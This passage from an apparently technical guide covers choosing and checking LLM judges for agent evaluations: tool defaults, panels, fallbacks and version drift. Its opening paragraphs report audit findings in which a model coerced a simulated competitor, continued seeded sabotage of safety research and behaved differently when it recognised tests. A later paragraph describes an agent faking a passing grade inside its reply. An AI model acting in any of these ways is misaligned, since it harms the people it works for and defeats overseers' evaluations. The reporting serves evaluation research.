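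The rubric also affects the judge's scores. In some Petri scenarios, the target discovers apparent wrongdoing by its employer and reports it to outsiders. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current AI systems, partly because they often misunderstand what they have found. For example, some targets tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. Another organisation might agree that this report was inappropriate but give credit for reporting a serious crime. A judge from another provider will still apply Anthropic's standard if it follows Anthropic's rubric.

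Outside evaluators, using their own scenarios, found weaknesses in Mythos Preview. Andon Labs tested an earlier version in a simulation where AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, and reported that the model was substantially more aggressive than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For example, the model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Anthropic acknowledges that its own testing of long-running competition between agents is still limited.

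Other outside partners tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research. It never did so unprompted. When they gave it a transcript in which small-scale sabotage had already begun, an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic considers this a fairly narrow weakness, and its own audit had found improvements on nearly all its safety measures. Using a different judge on Anthropic's own transcripts probably wouldn't have exposed the weakness unless they included a similar situation.

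These outside tests still depended on Anthropic, because the company decided which versions to share and published the findings in its own system card. Andon Labs didn't receive the final model, and Anthropic says it regrets this. For Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the outside testers UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design had access to the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The METR findings have their own section in the Mythos 5.2 card, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses them separately from the company's own assessments.

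An evaluator that publishes its own results has more independence. UK AISI has tested models for sabotage of safety research using its own scenarios and test software, and reported the results itself. Even with an outside evaluator, though, a target may recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI made its tests harder to tell apart from ordinary use, but models could still recognise alignment tests when asked to. If a target behaves better because it recognises a test, the transcript will mislead any judge, whichever company trained the judge.

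Anthropic reports that a judge found strong signs, in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for the better.

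Anthropic says it keeps much of its internal system private because future models might learn published scenarios from their training data. Publishing every scenario would let outsiders rerun the company's audit. Without publishing them, Anthropic could still give an outside evaluator confidential access to the scenarios, the rubric and a random sample of transcripts, and let that evaluator publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

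## How to configure a model pool

A team that tests its own agent usually chooses the judge through a software setting. If the team leaves the setting blank, the software uses a default judge, which in at least one widely used tool is the agent itself.

### How Inspect chooses a judge

Inspect looks for a judge in three places and uses the first one it finds:

1. the model named in the scorer, which is the part of the test that does the grading
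2. the model that the user has assigned to the "grader" role
3. the agent

A role is a label that stands in for a model's name, so a user can change the judge without editing the test. Suppose the bank compares two agents with this command:

```
inspect eval bank.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna,anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5
```

If the bank's scorer doesn't name a model either, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each grade their own replies. If GPT-6 Luna then scores 84% and Claude scores 80%, the bank can't tell whether the gap comes from the replies or the judges. The run finishes normally, so the mistake is easy to miss. UK AISI's *Using Models* documents this behaviour and the option that prevents it. Adding `--model-role grader=google/gemini-3.6-flash` to the command gives both agents the same judge.

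The test's author can also require the user to assign a judge. If the scorer uses `ModelRole("grader", required=True)`, Inspect stops with an error when no model is assigned to that role. Inspect checks only that a model is assigned, so the test will still run if the user picks the same model as the agent, or a related one.

A judge named in the scorer takes priority over the role, so if the test's author has specified a GPT model there, the bank's `--model-role` option won't replace it. A custom scorer has to look up the role when it grades an answer, because if it does so while the test is loading, it may not pick up the user's choice.

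### How Inspect combines a panel

A user can assign several models to the grader role. Each one grades every answer independently, and a grade wins only if more than half of the panel gives it. A judge whose reply contains no readable grade loses its vote but still counts towards the size of the panel. With three judges, this gives:

| Grades | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct, correct, incorrect | Correct |
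| Correct, correct, unreadable | Correct |
| Correct, incorrect, unreadable | Unscored |
| Correct, unreadable, unreadable | Unscored |

Inspect doesn't ask a judge again after an unreadable reply, and it leaves unscored answers out of the pass rate. Suppose 60 of the bank's 1,000 answers are unscored and 752 of the other 940 pass. The bank sees a pass rate of 80%, but the panel's rate on all 1,000 could be from 75.2% to 81.2%, depending on how the panel would have scored the other 60. Inspect keeps the individual votes in its log under "panel", so the bank can find the unscored answers and have someone grade them.

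The manual gives two different rules for ties. Under the majority rule, a panel of four judges that splits two against two leaves the answer unscored. *Using Models* says the grade from the first model in the list wins, so if that model were related to the agent, it would decide every tie. This second rule probably describes an older version, because UK AISI elsewhere calls picking the most common grade the "previous" behaviour and keeps it as an option. An odd number of judges prevents ties when there are only two possible grades.

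Inspect also protects the judge from the text it is grading. The judge's prompt includes the agent's reply, so an agent could imitate the marker that ends its answer and then add a passing grade. To prevent this, Inspect adds a random code to the markers, and the agent can't know this code when it writes its reply. Because the code changes with every request, no two grading prompts are identical, and grading the same answers again may give slightly different results. Many current models also reject the temperature setting that teams once used to make replies more repeatable. So a team should save the original grades and not count on reproducing them.

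### Defaults in other tools

MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge by default, according to its *Supported Models*. On the Databricks data platform, the default is instead a model that Databricks hosts. Users can also name another model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, an agent from OpenAI is judged by a model from its own provider, and an old one, released in 2024.

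Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service described earlier, has no default judge, so the user has to choose one. A team can also upload answers that it produced elsewhere, and Bedrock then grades them without calling an agent. In that case, the team has to keep track of which model wrote the answers.

Google's evaluation service uses a Gemini model as its judge. Google Cloud's *Configure a judge model* describes four ways to adjust it. A team can give the judge standing instructions (for example, to act as an expert evaluator), tune a Gemini model on the team's own grading data, or change how many times the judge grades each answer (four by default, and up to 32). For pairwise grading, the team can also have the service swap the order of the two answers in half of the calls, an option that is off by default. Grading each answer four times reduces random variation but doesn't remove the judge's systematic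 errors, because all four grades come from the same model.

| Tool | Judge if the user names none | When the agent and judge are related |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The agent | Always |
| MLflow | GPT-4o-mini | When the agent is an OpenAI model |
| MLflow on Databricks | A model hosted by Databricks | Depends on the hosted model |
| Amazon Bedrock | None; the user has to choose | Depends on the choice |
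| Google Cloud | A Gemini model | When the agent is a Google model |

None of these defaults takes the agent's provider into account. A team that wants an unrelated judge has to keep its own list of models and apply its own rule.

### What to record about each model

*JudgeArena*, an open-source tool, gives a useful starting point for such a list. Older benchmarks of chat answers, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, each came with their own software and usually a version of GPT-4 as the standard judge. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, put several of these benchmarks behind one command, with the judge as an option that the user can change. They also measured how well different judges agreed with people. The judges compared answers to 100 English prompts from 20 popular chat models, and people had already voted on the same comparisons:

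| Judge | Provider | Kappa with human votes (95% interval) | Price per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 0.17 (0.14 to 0.20) | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Google | 0.17 (0.13 to 0.20) | $0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Alibaba | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | $4.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.16) | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | OpenAI | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) | $0.36 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | Skywork | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | $0.74 |

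Price is a poor guide to quality here. Qwen3.5 122B cost about 17 times as much as Gemma 4 31B and agreed with people no better. All the kappas are low because the task is subjective and the 20 chat models are close in quality. When Lushtaku and colleagues labelled 200 prompts themselves, their own kappa was only 0.2. The bank should expect much higher agreement on a narrow question, such as whether a reply gives the right delivery date. It can therefore take prices from a table like this, but it has to measure agreement on its own replies.

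An entry in the bank's pool might look like this:

```
model:      Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B
provider:   Skywork
family:     Skywork-Critic
lineage:    Llama 3.1 70B (Meta)
host:       the bank's own server
version:    fingerprint of the downloaded model files
price:      $0.74 per 1,000 comparisons (estimate)
agreement:  not yet measured on the bank's replies
```

The lineage field lists the models from which a model descends, including any whose output its developer trained it on. Skywork-Critic is a modified version of Meta's Llama, so it is a poor choice of judge for a Llama agent, even though the two have different providers. Perplexity's Decider, a decision model discussed earlier, is a poor choice for Qwen agents for the same reason. Most companies disclose little about their training data, so "none known" in this field doesn't mean that two models are unrelated.

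The version field should identify one exact model. For a model on the bank's own server, this can be a hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if the files change. For a hosted model, the best available identifier is usually a name with a date in it. Bedrock's name for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes the date 20250929, but its names for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have no date, so you can't tell from those names which release is running.

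Agreement is best stored separately for each agent and each question, because a judge can be reliable on one agent's mistakes and miss another's.

### A rule for choosing the judge

With these fields filled in, the choice of judge takes only a few steps:

```
choose_judge(agent, question, pool, threshold):
    judges = all models in pool
    remove judges that share a provider, family or lineage with agent
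    remove judges whose agreement on (agent, question) is below threshold
    if no judges remain: stop with an error
    return the judge with the highest agreement
```

Take the bank's Qwen agent from the earlier example, whose lineage includes GPT because the bank fine-tuned it on a GPT model's replies. Suppose the bank has set a threshold of 0.70 and measured these kappas:

| Judge | Kappa with the bank's labels | Result |
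|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.84 | Removed because the agent learned from GPT's replies |
| Claude | 0.81 | Chosen |
| Qwen | 0.79 | Removed because it belongs to the agent's family |
| Gemini | 0.78 | Qualifies, but agrees slightly less than Claude |
| Llama | 0.52 | Removed because its agreement is below 0.70 |

With a few hundred labels, the gap between 0.81 and 0.78 could easily be due to chance, so the bank could reasonably choose the cheaper one.

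The rule excludes the GPT judge even though it agreed best with the bank's labels on this agent's replies. The bank loses little here, because Claude is nearly as good and is less likely to become lenient when the bank retrains its agent on more GPT text. The bank would lose more if Claude and Gemini had also scored around 0.5. The rule would then stop with an error, which is better than choosing a judge related to the agent without warning. The bank could decide to use the GPT judge anyway and label more of the agent's failures to correct for the judge's leniency.

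### Comparing agents from several providers

The rule picks a judge for one agent. If a team applies it separately to several agents, they may get different judges, and comparing their scores can be misleading because some judges are more generous than others.

Suppose three companies each supply one agent and one judge. The three agents are equally good and all deserve 70 points. Judge A gives every agent 6 points too many, judge B is accurate, and judge C gives every agent 6 points too few. None of them favours its own company's agent. To be safe, the bank still drops the grade that each agent got from its own company's judge (in brackets) and averages the other two:

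| | Judge A (+6) | Judge B (0) | Judge C (−6) | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | (76) | 70 | 64 | 67 |
| Agent B | 76 | (70) | 64 | 70 |
| Agent C | 76 | 70 | (64) | 73 |

The bank now sees a 6-point gap between agents of equal quality. Agent A comes last because its company makes the most generous judge, and the bank dropped that judge's grade from agent A's average but kept it in the other two agents' averages.

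Differences of this size are realistic. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the most generous and the harshest judge were 219 points apart, compared with 12 points out of 100 in the bank's example. Yet all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation measures whether a judge puts essays in the right order, so it doesn't show whether the judge scores all of them too high or too low.

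The simplest fix is to have one judge from a fourth company score all three agents. If that judge takes 4 points off every score, each agent gets 66, and the bank correctly sees a tie. But if the agents already come from all the leading companies, there may be no good judge from a fourth.

The other remedy is to keep the six remaining grades and estimate how generous each judge is:

grade = agent's quality + judge's generosity

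Agent B got 76 from judge A and 64 from judge C, so judge A is 12 points more generous than judge C. Agent C got 76 from judge A and 70 from judge B, so judge A is 6 points more generous than judge B. If the three generosity values have to add up to zero, they must be +6 for judge A, 0 for judge B and −6 for judge C. Subtracting each judge's value from the grades it gave turns all six grades into 70.

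Real grades contain random error, so the estimates won't fit this neatly. Agents A and B can be compared directly through judge C, who graded both. They can also be compared indirectly through agent C, by adding A's lead over C with judge B to C's lead over B with judge A. The indirect route uses four grades instead of two, so it is twice as noisy (in variance) if all grades are equally reliable. The best estimate therefore weights them like this:

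A's lead over B = 2/3 × (direct comparison) + 1/3 × (indirect comparison)

A standard regression on agent and judge does this automatically. Sunkavalli used a more elaborate version, the many-facet Rasch model, which education researchers developed to separate how severely human examiners mark from the quality of the work.

The method assumes that each judge is equally generous to every unrelated agent. A large gap between the direct and indirect comparisons suggests that this assumption is wrong. One judge might be harsh only on short answers, which would lower the scores of an agent that writes briefly. A single number for each judge can't correct that. The bank would need human labels to find out which comparison to trust.

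### Fallbacks that change the judge

A team that reaches its judge through a gateway may get some grades from another model. Many companies use a gateway, a service that passes requests on to models from several providers. MLflow recommends gateways for judges, partly because they can switch to another provider when one fails. Cloudflare's *Fallbacks* describes a gateway that switches after an error or when a reply takes too long.

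Suppose the bank's GPT agent gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its Claude judge passes 10% of the wrong answers. One night, Claude times out on 400 of the requests, and the gateway sends them to a GPT model that passes 30% of this agent's wrong answers. If 80 of the wrong answers are among those 400, the GPT judge passes 24 of them, while Claude would have passed 8. The agent's pass rate rises by 1.6 percentage points although its answers are no better.

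To prevent this, the bank should choose fallback judges by the same rule it uses for the main judge. If no second judge qualifies, it can leave the affected answers ungraded and submit them again later.

When Claude's safety classifiers decline a request, the fallback depends on what the request is about. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the permitted replacements, all of which are Claude models. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 can replace Claude Fable 5.1. If a team uses Fable 5.1 to judge an Opus 4.8 agent, this fallback can result in Opus 4.8 judging its own output.

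If the agent comes from another company, the replacement judge is still unrelated to it, but may be stricter or more lenient than the original judge. The affected answers also aren't a random sample, because the classifiers look for topics such as malware and dangerous biology. In a security test, the original judge could therefore grade the harmless items while the replacement grades the items that matter most.

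The agent can change in the same way. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that after a fallback, the service may send later turns of the conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour. The judge then grades a conversation that two models wrote. Anthropic's reply always names the model that answered. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records both the requested model and the one that answered, for agents and judges. A team can filter its results for these cases before calculating a pass rate.

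### When the judge's version changes

The name of a hosted judge can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Sunkavalli found that several model names in the essay study were aliases, which a provider can point to a new version at any time. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable halfway through the study. When the study compared older and newer versions of five models, scores shifted in all five cases, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that changed versions between two years could mistake such a shift for a sharp change in its pupils' writing.

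Teams sometimes assume that newer judges are stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this on proposals for machine-learning research. They used open models, so they could be sure exactly which version was running. The table shows how the average score moved, in standard deviations, and how many of the top 30% of proposals dropped out of that group under the new version. Some of this turnover would occur even if the same version graded everything twice, so the last column gives only the part beyond that:

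| Change of version | Average score | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so a person who read a few of its replies might not have noticed the problem. The old version was also unreliable, so most of the 59% turnover isn't due to the change. Neither version showed this collapse when grading computer code, so a team has to test a new judge on the kind of material it will grade.

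The average can mislead. For example, the new version of Gemma was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. Adding a fixed number of points to every score couldn't have restored the old ranking.

An upgrade may not make the judge more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax models and four sizes of Qwen3 on four sets of answers that people had already judged. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it. With Qwen3, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters reliably improved accuracy, and only on two of the four sets of answers. On one of the other two, the 32-billion version was slightly less accurate than the 1.7-billion one.

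The best judge also differed between sets. GLM-5.1 led on two, MiniMax-M2.7 on a third and mimo-v2-pro on the fourth. A team that switches to a newer judge because it leads a public ranking may therefore get a worse judge for its own task.

### One model under several names

In MLflow, as in Inspect, a model's name depends on its host. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can be `anthropic:/claude-sonnet-4-5` or `databricks:/databricks-claude-sonnet-4-5`. On Bedrock, its name is `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0`. Software that takes the first word of an MLflow name as the provider would treat Anthropic and Databricks as different providers and accept Claude on Databricks as an unrelated judge for a Claude agent.

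Names on Microsoft's Azure can be even less informative. UK AISI notes that Inspect users on Azure enter the name of their own deployment, which might be something like "support-judge".

If two of the three judges on the bank's panel are the same Claude model on different hosts, they will agree on most answers, and whenever they agree they will decide the result. The selection rule should therefore detect duplicates by comparing the provider, family and version fields in the pool, never the names that users type.

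### Customer data at a second company

Using an outside judge gives a second company access to customers' conversations, and a fallback can send them to a third company that the bank's lawyers have never reviewed. To prevent this, the pool's host field can also record whether the bank has approved that host for customer data, and the software can check for approval before every request, including fallbacks.

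If the bank runs the judge on its own computers, it doesn't have to send the data anywhere. MLflow can use local models through the program Ollama, and *JudgeArena* can run both agents and judges locally. A local judge no longer has to be a weaker one. Gemma 4 31B, an open model that anyone can download, had the joint highest agreement in Lushtaku and colleagues' comparison. The bank would need suitable hardware and staff to maintain it, but the model couldn't change unless the bank replaced it.

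### What to log

Logging too little can make results hard to interpret, as happened in an experiment by Yang and colleagues. They had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and some weak judges seemed to improve. One pair's final verdicts were 32 percentage points more accurate than its first ones. But when the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The team hadn't saved the judges' full replies or noted which verdicts were unreadable, so it couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much from correcting these default votes.

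For each grade, the bank should save:

- the model it requested, the model that answered, and the host
- the version and a fingerprint of the judge's prompt
- the judge's full reply, the grade that the software extracted, and whether the extraction worked
- the order of the answers, if the judge compared two

Inspect already saves much of this, and UK AISI's *Changelog* shows that releases from October 2026 also log the provider's ID for each request. The bank could use that ID if it has to ask the provider about a strange grade.

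Each run also needs a record of its settings and totals. *JudgeArena* writes one automatically, with the exact command, the software versions, every setting the user left at its default, and fingerprints of the prompt and the list of questions. In a sample record of 30 comparisons, the first model won 3, lost 23 and tied 2, and 2 were missing. The record gives a win rate of 14.3%, which counts each tie as half a win and leaves out the missing comparisons. A reader needs the count of missing comparisons to see that the rate would be 20% if the model had won both.

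Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete record can't make a run fully repeatable when a hosted model changes. The record does let a team check whether anything on its own side changed.

### When to check the judge again

The bank can detect a change in its judge by periodically regrading a fixed set of old answers that have human labels. Since the answers stay the same, a change in their grades means the judge has changed. If only the grades on new answers change, the cause is probably the agent or the customers' questions. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical method for telling a changed judge from a changed system. Its tests include a judge that keeps the same model but gets a stricter prompt, so the bank should also regrade the old answers after changing the judge's prompt.

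A small set of answers is enough to detect large changes. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, each with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. The bank would need more answers than this for pass-or-fail grades, because they carry less information than a score out of 1,000.

For a planned change of judge, Zhang and Yang propose a larger test of about 200 judge calls. The team grades the same varied set of answers with the old and new versions, then asks three questions in order:

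1. Can the new judge still tell good answers from bad ones? If more than half of its scores are identical, or good and bad answers get nearly the same scores, the team shouldn't use it.
2. Has the order of the answers changed by more than it does when one version grades them twice? If so, the team should grade all its old answers again with the new judge, or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the general level of the scores changed, so that more than 10% of answers move across the pass mark? If so, the team can adjust the scores.

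Zhang and Yang tried the test on a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new judge was stricter but still separated good proposals from bad ones, and 12.5% of the test proposals crossed the pass mark, so the test result called for an adjustment. On a larger set of proposals, 33% crossed it, and the adjustment reduced this to 19%. The test detected the right kind of problem but underestimated its size. Zhang and Yang also chose the cut-off values after seeing some of their data, so the values are only a starting point for other teams.

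The bank could use a schedule like this:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| New version, prompt or host for the judge | Grade the full labelled set again and compare it with the old grades |
| New version of the agent | Label a sample of its answers, including failures, and measure the judge's agreement again |
| A fallback model graded some answers | Grade those answers again with the original judge |
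| No known change | Grade a small part of the labelled set again every week |

The bank also has to replace some of the labelled answers as its products and customers' questions change. A judge may still correctly grade answers to last year's questions about lost cards but make mistakes on answers about a new type of account that the set doesn't cover.
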